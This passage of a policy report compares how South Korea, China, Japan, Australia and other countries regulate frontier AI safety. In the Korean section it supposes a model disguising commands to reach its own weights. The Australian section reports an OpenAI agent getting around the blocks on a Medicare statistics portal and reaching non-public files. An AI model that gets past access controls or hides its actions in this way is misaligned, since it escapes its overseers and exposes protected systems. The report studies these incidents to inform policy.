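The draft notice also covers companies that adapt someone else's model, an issue the American bills leave open. A company that brings a system under Article 32 by substantially modifying it would take on all the duties. The notice counts all computing related to training, including fine-tuning and data preparation, but lets developers leave out operations that did not materially improve the model's performance, presumably including abandoned trial runs.

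Suppose one company trains a model with 9.5×10^25 operations, just below the threshold, so it has no duties under Article 32. Another company then adds 8×10^24 operations, bringing the total to 1.03×10^26. If the change counts as substantial and the system meets the other two conditions, the second company must assess risks across the whole life cycle, including the first company's training.

BSA (2026), the software trade association, objected to this in comments to the ministry on 24 August. It argued that the company with the least information about the original training would carry the entire burden, and asked the ministry to limit that company's duties to the risks its own changes create. The complaint is fair, but under BSA's remedy nobody would be responsible for about 92 per cent of the training in the example. It would be better to make the first company disclose its test results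 and the model's known weaknesses when it supplies a model so close to the threshold.

BSA, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, also complained that the notice does not define a substantial modification. According to Eichen, the guidelines give examples, such as retraining a third or more of the parameters or connecting the model to a high-impact system. But the examples are not binding, so a company cannot rely on them as it could on a definition, and the second has little to do with computing power.

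BSA's best objection is to the draft's definition of an incident, which is a case where an AI failure or similar event makes a risk materialize or seriously harms public safety. Risk includes any possible violation of fundamental rights, which under the Korean constitution include privacy, property, expression and the choice of an occupation. BSA fears that companies will report trivial errors, or will assess fewer risks so that they have less to report. It wants the ministry to limit the definition to events that cause death, serious injury or major property damage.

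That would make the rule clearer, but it would also exclude some of the most useful warnings. For example, a model that disguises its commands to reach its own weights may hurt nobody. The Korean ministry could add a category for such deception, as Illinois has. BSA asked for the deadline to run only from when a company confirms an incident. That request is harder to support, since it would reward slow investigations.

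### Will Article 32 last in its present form?

BSA mainly asked the ministry to postpone the notice. In March 2026 the ministry had set up a study group of academics, industry associations and civil society to look at improving the act. BSA, which is a member, expects the group to examine whether compute is still the right test, whether the duties should apply to models or to the systems built on them, and who should be responsible for them. A binding notice could settle those questions before the group answers them.

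Before the law took effect, *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), published by the American think tank ITIF, criticized the compute threshold as blunt and the reporting as process-heavy, and called for performance-based rules. The second criticism applies more to the guidelines than to Article 32, because Article 32 does require a result, which is that the developer reduces the risk.

Legislators filed nine bills to amend South Korea's AI Basic Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026 (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). One, from Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party and nine colleagues, would let the state designate and manage high-risk models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. This would come closer to a law on catastrophic risk than Article 32 does. Another, from Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party, would make companies set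 the limits of an AI agent's authority in advance. As 안 describes them, neither bill would require a published framework.

The government wants stronger safeguards without slower development. In September the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, wrote that moderating the pace was different for a leading country than for one still catching up. He wanted to accelerate research and industrial use while having brakes that work, according to 박 (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 "AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지*. A framework mandate is compatible with that position because it does not delay releases. But in mid-November 김 (2026), in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*, still described Article 32 as a duty to report to the minister.

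### China: approval before release, but for other risks

China has no statute comparable to Article 32 or to the American framework laws. Its main binding rules on models like ChatGPT are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other bodies issued in 2023. A company must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities if it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes any popular chatbot.

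China's rules give officials more control over a model's release than any American state has. A developer in China must satisfy the regulator before launching a model, whereas one in California can launch after publishing its framework. The Chinese regulator publishes the names of registered services but not their assessments, so the public learns very little about how a model passed.

The assessments mostly concern content. In February 2024, the national cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document listing 31 risks, grouped under violations of socialist values, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, infringement of other people's rights, and unreliability in sensitive services. Companies had to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and their models had to give acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of a sample of at least 1,000. The committee also advised providers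 to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves, or help with biological and chemical weapons. It set no test for any of these risks, so a model with dangerous knowledge of virology could still pass. A national standard on the same subject followed in November 2025.

The 2023 measures also exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory could train a highly capable model and use it internally without registering anything.

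The same standards committee addressed catastrophic risk more directly in its AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024, and at greater length in a second version a year later. The framework is the committee's advice to the whole industry, whereas the safety frameworks California requires are companies' accounts of their own models. The second version recommends measures against loss of human control and the misuse of knowledge about weapons, but companies are not legally required to follow them. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls on the state to strengthen monitoring and assessment of AI risks but gives developers no specific duty.

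Chinese developers have also made voluntary promises. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments, and in December 2024 seventeen companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Huawei, signed safety commitments arranged by a Chinese industry alliance. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI went further and released a detailed framework for managing frontier risks. It proposes "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings, much like the thresholds in Western frameworks. Chinese legislators could use it as a domestic model for a law requiring safety frameworks.

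China's economic planning agency announced on 3 November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). Life-cycle standards could close the gap in coverage of internal models, because the life cycle begins with training. But standards set the same requirements for every company, instead of requiring each one to state what it will do, as a framework mandate does. Given how China has regulated AI so far, binding standards with confidential filings seem more likely than published frameworks.

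### Vietnam and Kazakhstan

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, passed in December 2025, took effect on 1 March 2026. It sorts AI systems into high, medium and low risk by the harm they could do to people's lives, health and rights, to the public interest or to national security. Providers must classify their own systems before putting them into use and notify the science ministry of any that are medium or high risk. High-risk systems also need continuing risk management, records, human oversight and a conformity assessment, which checks them against technical requirements. Companies must report serious incidents. Systems already in use when the law took effect have until March 2027 to comply, or until September 2027 in health, education and finance.

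These duties are stricter than Article 32 in one respect, because some high-risk systems need an outside assessment before anyone may use them. But the law regulates systems according to their use, as the EU's rules for high-risk AI do, and a typical example is a diagnostic tool in a hospital. A general-purpose model that could help design a weapon is hard to classify this way, because the danger does not depend on the use its developer intended. The law's reference to national security might cover such a model, but the law does not require the developer to publish how it would handle the risk.

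Kazakhstan's AI law, in force since January 2026, also grades systems by risk. It bans certain uses, including manipulation and social scoring, in which an authority rates people by their behaviour. The law mainly covers how individuals are treated, not catastrophes caused by frontier models.

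## Why did Japan, Taiwan, Singapore and Australia choose voluntary rules?

Japan, Taiwan and Singapore do not require safety frameworks by law, mainly because their governments want more companies to build and use AI and expect existing laws to deal with most of the harm. Australia took the same view in its National AI Plan of December 2025. But on 10 November 2026, after an OpenAI agent broke into a government health portal, Australia announced that frontier developers would have to publish safety frameworks, though it has not yet introduced a bill.

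| | Main text | What a frontier developer must do | Has anyone proposed a framework mandate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | AI Promotion Act, 2025 | Cooperate with the government; no penalty for refusing | Something close to one, in a party outline of 2024 |
| Taiwan | AI Basic Act, 2025 | Nothing specific until ministries write rules | Apparently not |
| Singapore | Model governance frameworks and testing tools | Nothing; all of it is advice | Apparently not |
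| Australia | National AI Plan, 2025, and six duties announced in 2026 | Obey existing law, until parliament passes the new duties | Yes, the government itself |

### Japan: a duty to cooperate

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025. According to White & Case's *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law*, it was the country's first law expressly about AI, and it sets policies and principles instead of detailed prohibitions. The official outline on the government website Japanese Law Translation gives the aim as becoming "the friendliest country to develop and utilize AI".

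According to Hogan Lovells' *APAC AI Monitor* (2025), the act says businesses must try to use AI to become more efficient and create new industries, and must cooperate with government measures. It sets no penalty for failing to do either.

Japan's government can collect information, investigate cases in which AI infringes people's rights and interests, and give companies guidance or advice. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* says the government may also name companies that violate their obligations, but the law firm Oh-Ebashi (2025) described this only as a possibility raised in policy discussions. Publicity might influence a Japanese bank that depends on its reputation at home, but it would have less effect on a foreign laboratory already used to criticism.

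The act can do little about catastrophic risk. Japanese officials could advise the invented developer with the 200-question virology quiz to test its model with a search tool. If the company declined, they could advise it again and perhaps name it publicly. The power to investigate is also better suited to a hiring program that has rejected women than to a dangerous model that nobody has yet misused.

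Under the act, the government approved guidelines on the appropriate development and use of AI on 19 December 2025 and a basic plan four days later. The plan is meant to spread the use of AI, strengthen Japanese development, make AI more trustworthy and prepare society to work with it. Neither document requires developers to publish a safety framework.

Japan had considered stricter rules. In February 2024 a working group of the governing Liberal Democratic Party published an outline of a law on large foundation models, which would have applied to developers designated by the government. They would have had to test their models for safety, bring in outsiders for high-risk areas, protect unreleased weights and report on their compliance, with penalties for violations. These duties followed the voluntary commitments that American companies had made to the White House in 2023. The proposal was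 not quite a framework mandate, because the state would have decided what developers had to do, as in South Korea, but it would have covered many of the same subjects.

The final act left all of this out. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* attributes the choice to Japan's low rates of AI adoption and investment. The drafters avoided strict rules and penalties that could discourage companies from experimenting. That approach makes sense for a country that uses too little AI, but it does not explain why Japan dropped duties that would have applied only to the largest models. Requiring OpenAI to report its safety tests, for example, would be unlikely to discourage a hospital from buying a diagnostic tool.

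### Taiwan: principles first, rules later

Taiwan's legislature passed its AI Basic Act on 23 December 2025. A basic act states principles, assigns tasks to the government, and leaves most duties on companies to later laws. This one has seven principles: sustainable development and well-being, human autonomy, privacy and data governance, security and safety, transparency and explainability, fairness, and accountability. The act does not require companies to have a safety framework, though one would serve at least three of these principles.

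The Ministry of Digital Affairs must develop a way of classifying AI risks compatible with international practice. Other ministries then write rules for their own fields, so the health ministry would deal with diagnostic software and the financial regulator with lending. The government must also review existing laws and propose any changes the act requires.

This division of labour leaves general-purpose models without an obvious regulator, as in Britain. The digital ministry could recommend safety frameworks as part of its risk classification, but it would probably need a new law to punish a developer that ignored them. The act also exempts most research from its rules on responsibility for high-risk applications until the developer tests the system in real conditions or offers it to others, so a model used only inside a laboratory could stay exempt indefinitely.

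The Taiwanese government's first draft of the AI Basic Act, in July 2024, was already a statement of principles, and requiring safety frameworks by law does not seem to have been a serious option at any stage.

### Singapore: advice and testing tools

Singapore has relied on published advice since 2019, when it issued its first Model AI Governance Framework. It added a version for generative AI in 2024 and one for AI agents on 22 January 2026. Like China's AI Safety Governance Framework, these documents are government advice, not the safety frameworks that California requires large developers to write.

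The framework for agents recommends that organisations limit an agent's risks before deploying it, keep people accountable, apply technical controls, and help users act responsibly. A shop using an agent to handle refunds, for example, might give it access to the order database but not to payroll, and require an employee to approve any refund above $500. The shop would then test the agent, log its actions, and tell customers they were dealing with software. This advice is useful to the shop, and much of it would reduce the harm from a badly behaved model. But most of it is for businesses that use agents, with much less for the laboratory that trained the model.

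Singapore also provides software for testing AI systems. AI Verify, launched in 2022, lets a company check a system against a set of governance principles, and Project Moonshot, from 2024, tests large language models and helps users attack them to find weaknesses. Officials can update these tools much faster than a parliament can amend a statute. A company that runs the tests learns something about its product, which it might not do by writing a policy document. However, the company decides whether to run the tests, share the results or act on bad ones.

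In 2023 an official of the Infocomm Media Development Authority, which publishes the frameworks, told CNBC that Singapore was not looking at regulating AI at that point and wanted to learn from industry first. Singapore does not object to binding rules in general. In 2024 it banned digitally manipulated videos that misrepresent election candidates during a campaign. The government seems willing to legislate once it can define a specific harm, which is harder to do for the risks that safety frameworks address.

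### Australia's abandoned guardrails

Australia proposed binding rules in September 2024, when Ed Husic, then industry minister, released the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024) for comment. The paper proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings. The first would have required organisations to establish, implement and publish an accountability process, according to TechRepublic's *Australia Proposes Mandatory Guardrails for AI*. Others covered testing before deployment, human oversight, records that outsiders could use to assess compliance, and conformity assessments, according to MinterEllison's *Responsible use of AI*.

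The guardrails could have covered every developer of a general-purpose model. Thomson Geer's *Australian Government takes the next step to legislate AI in Australia* reports that the government proposed to treat all such models as high-risk, because their range of uses makes the dangers hard to foresee. The government also asked whether to cover only some of them. A rule covering all of them would have been broader than a framework mandate and less well targeted. Without a compute threshold, a university's small language model might have faced the same ten requirements as OpenAI's largest.

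The Australian Information Industry Association, which had taken part in the advisory group behind the proposed guardrails, urged the government to adopt them before the next election (AIIA, 2024). In November a Senate committee recommended a dedicated AI law for the whole economy and wanted the list of high-risk uses to name general-purpose models explicitly (Parliament of Australia, *Final report*, 2024). In their *Dissenting report*, opposition senators McGrath and Reynolds agreed that AI policy should protect national security and democratic institutions, but not at the expense of the opportunities AI offers.

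The government had not legislated by the May 2025 election, and Husic lost his post afterwards. In August the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, called for a pause. It estimated that AI could add A$116 billion to the economy over a decade, Information Age reported in *AI laws should be a last resort*. The commission's final report in December supported AI-specific rules only for clear gaps that neither existing law nor a technology-neutral rule could fill (Productivity Commission, 2025).

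The commission's estimate that AI might add A$116 billion over ten years is weak evidence against the guardrails, because it doesn't measure how much regulation would reduce that gain. The commission itself called the estimate back-of-the-envelope. If the guardrails had reduced the gain by 1 per cent, they would have cost the country about A$1.2 billion over the ten years, which a government might reasonably pay to avoid a serious accident. A rule for a handful of foreign developers would presumably have cost far less.

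The National AI Plan of December 2025 did not adopt the guardrails. Established laws would "remain the foundation", with each regulator responsible for its own field, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*. A new AI Safety Institute would test models and advise the regulators. The government promised it would "not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation was needed. It did not answer the Senate committee until April 2026, when it compared AI to electricity and the internet in the department's *Australian Government response* (2026).

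### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI model researching public spending on medicines got around the blocks on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme, and reached files that were not public. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reports that, according to ministers, the model obtained no personal details and the government has since published the data. OpenAI did not tell the government until September.

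Australian policy had begun to change before the public knew of the breach. In July, *AI in Australia's interests*, by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, promised a set of Australian Standards for AI. But that month Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, still spoke of relying on every relevant regulator and on "laws that already exist", strengthened where necessary, as quoted in Kate Chaney's *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026). By late September, ministers were preparing laws for 2027 that might require companies to report such breaches, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026).

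In October, a parliamentary committee with members from both main parties went further and recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted companies to be allowed to train new models in Australia only if security agencies could see the models early. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to the committee and said the company would support compulsory incident reports.

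The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the government's plan on 10 November. As EconoTimes lists them, frontier developers would have six duties:

- maintain security controls during development and deployment
- manage serious risks from their models
- permit independent evaluations
- report incidents quickly
- publish safety and security frameworks
- comply with updated standards as the technology changes

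A new Australian regulator could impose "significant penalties", and the AI Safety Institute would carry out the evaluations, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The duties would apply to every frontier company that wants to operate in Australia, according to an Associated Press report in Deccan Chronicle, *Australia To Launch AI Safety Regulator After OpenAI's Breach of Government Portal* (2026).

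On the same day, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered in September, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). One was to consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if a model it had developed did something harmful and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

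### How far would the Australian plan go?

If parliament enacts all six duties, Australia will require safety frameworks by law and have several provisions that the American state laws lack. A public body would evaluate the models, whereas Illinois relies on private auditors to check whether a developer followed its framework. The duty to manage serious risks could also be used against the developer with the virology quiz, much as South Korea's Article 32 could.

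The announcement defines frontier companies as developers of the most technologically advanced models, but gives no threshold for compute, revenue or spending. The government has not set penalty amounts or a date for a bill, and none of the published summaries mentions a duty for companies to follow their own frameworks. White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, describes "ongoing" framework disclosures, which suggests that companies would have to keep their frameworks up to date. If the law doesn't expressly require companies to follow them, the regulator would have to argue that a company that broke its own rules had also mismanaged a serious risk.

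Finding staff may be just as hard. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked the government where it would find people able to test these models. Australia would have the legal right of access that Britain lacks, but it would struggle to use that right fully without enough experts.

The breach is a better argument for requiring incident reports than for requiring frameworks. OpenAI had been publishing a framework for years and had been subject to California's law since January. A framework on catastrophic risk would not necessarily have covered an agent that gets around a block on a statistics website. A 72-hour reporting deadline like Illinois's would have required OpenAI to tell Australian officials by 21 June, if the rule had covered the incident and OpenAI had recognised it on the day it happened.

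In late November the parliamentary committee published its final report, which made more than 40 recommendations and endorsed a safety regulator, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. The committee also supported training frontier models in Australia, with conditions on the companies that do so (Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*). The Queenslander's *Good cop, bad cop* (2026) describes a government trying to punish poor safety without discouraging investment, and the committee was trying to do much the same.

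### Which explanations survive the Korean comparison?

None of the four countries has a developer at the frontier. This may help to explain why their governments had little expertise and little urgency, but it cannot explain why they chose voluntary rules. A framework law would fall almost entirely on foreign companies, which might make it seem pointless but also means that no local company would have to bear the cost. South Korea has more ambitious model developers than any of the four, including Naver and LG, and so had more reason to hesitate, but it legislated anyway. Its Article 32 will probably apply mostly to American models. Australia, too, now wants to regulate companies that are nearly all based abroad.

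Confidence in existing law was the official reason in Australia and an important one in Japan. That confidence is justified for many harms. For example, discrimination law still applies when a bank uses AI to discriminate, and a regulator already exists to enforce it. The Medicare breach exposed a case that older laws may not cover, because computer crime laws usually require that a person intended the intrusion. When a journalist asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, Albanese did not answer directly. Even the Productivity Commission's strict test allows new rules to fill a gap of that kind, so Australia's change of course is more consistent with its earlier policy than it looks. South Korea also had laws on privacy and computer intrusion, but it did not wait for such a gap to appear before making new rules.

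Competition for investment influenced all four governments, most openly Japan's. But South Korea was competing for the same investment, and it kept binding duties, with tiny fines and a lenient first year. Competition therefore explains weak penalties better than it explains having no duties.

The investment argument also depends on what triggers the law. If a duty applies to anyone who sells a model in the country, a company cannot escape it by building its data centre elsewhere. A framework mandate like California's works this way, so it gives investors little reason to leave. The Australian committee's condition on early access would instead apply to companies that train in Australia, so a developer could avoid it by training in Texas.

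American pressure is real, but its timing does not fit most of these choices well. Vice President JD Vance warned other governments against tightening their rules on US technology companies at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, and Taiwan spent much of that year negotiating over tariffs. Singapore had chosen guidance in 2019, Japan had set out its ambition to be the most AI-friendly country in a 2024 white paper, and Taiwan's first draft also dates from 2024. Australia is the most plausible case, since its National AI Plan mentions a forthcoming technology agreement with the United States, but the Productivity Commission had already made a domestic case for dropping the guardrails. South Korea signed its own technology agreement with Washington in October 2025, and its AI law still took effect less than three months later.

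Governments may also expect to benefit from foreign laws without passing their own, since anyone in Singapore or Tokyo can read a framework published in California. Officials in the four countries do not seem to have relied on this argument publicly. The Medicare breach showed two problems with depending on foreign laws. California, like Illinois, generally makes a loss of control reportable only if somebody dies or is injured, and any report would have gone to Sacramento, not Canberra. South Korea avoids the second problem by having developers file with its own ministry.

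Timing may explain more than any of these. In 2024 South Korea, Japan and Australia all had proposals for binding duties that would have covered the largest models. South Korea passed its law less than a month before Donald Trump returned to office and the international mood turned against regulation. Japan and Australia had not yet passed theirs, and both chose something weaker in 2025. Three countries are too few to prove that timing was the cause, and it cannot explain Taiwan and Singapore, which had no such proposals. But it would explain why South Korea's outcome differed, and it suggests that Japan and Australia came closer to binding rules than what they chose in 2025 implies.
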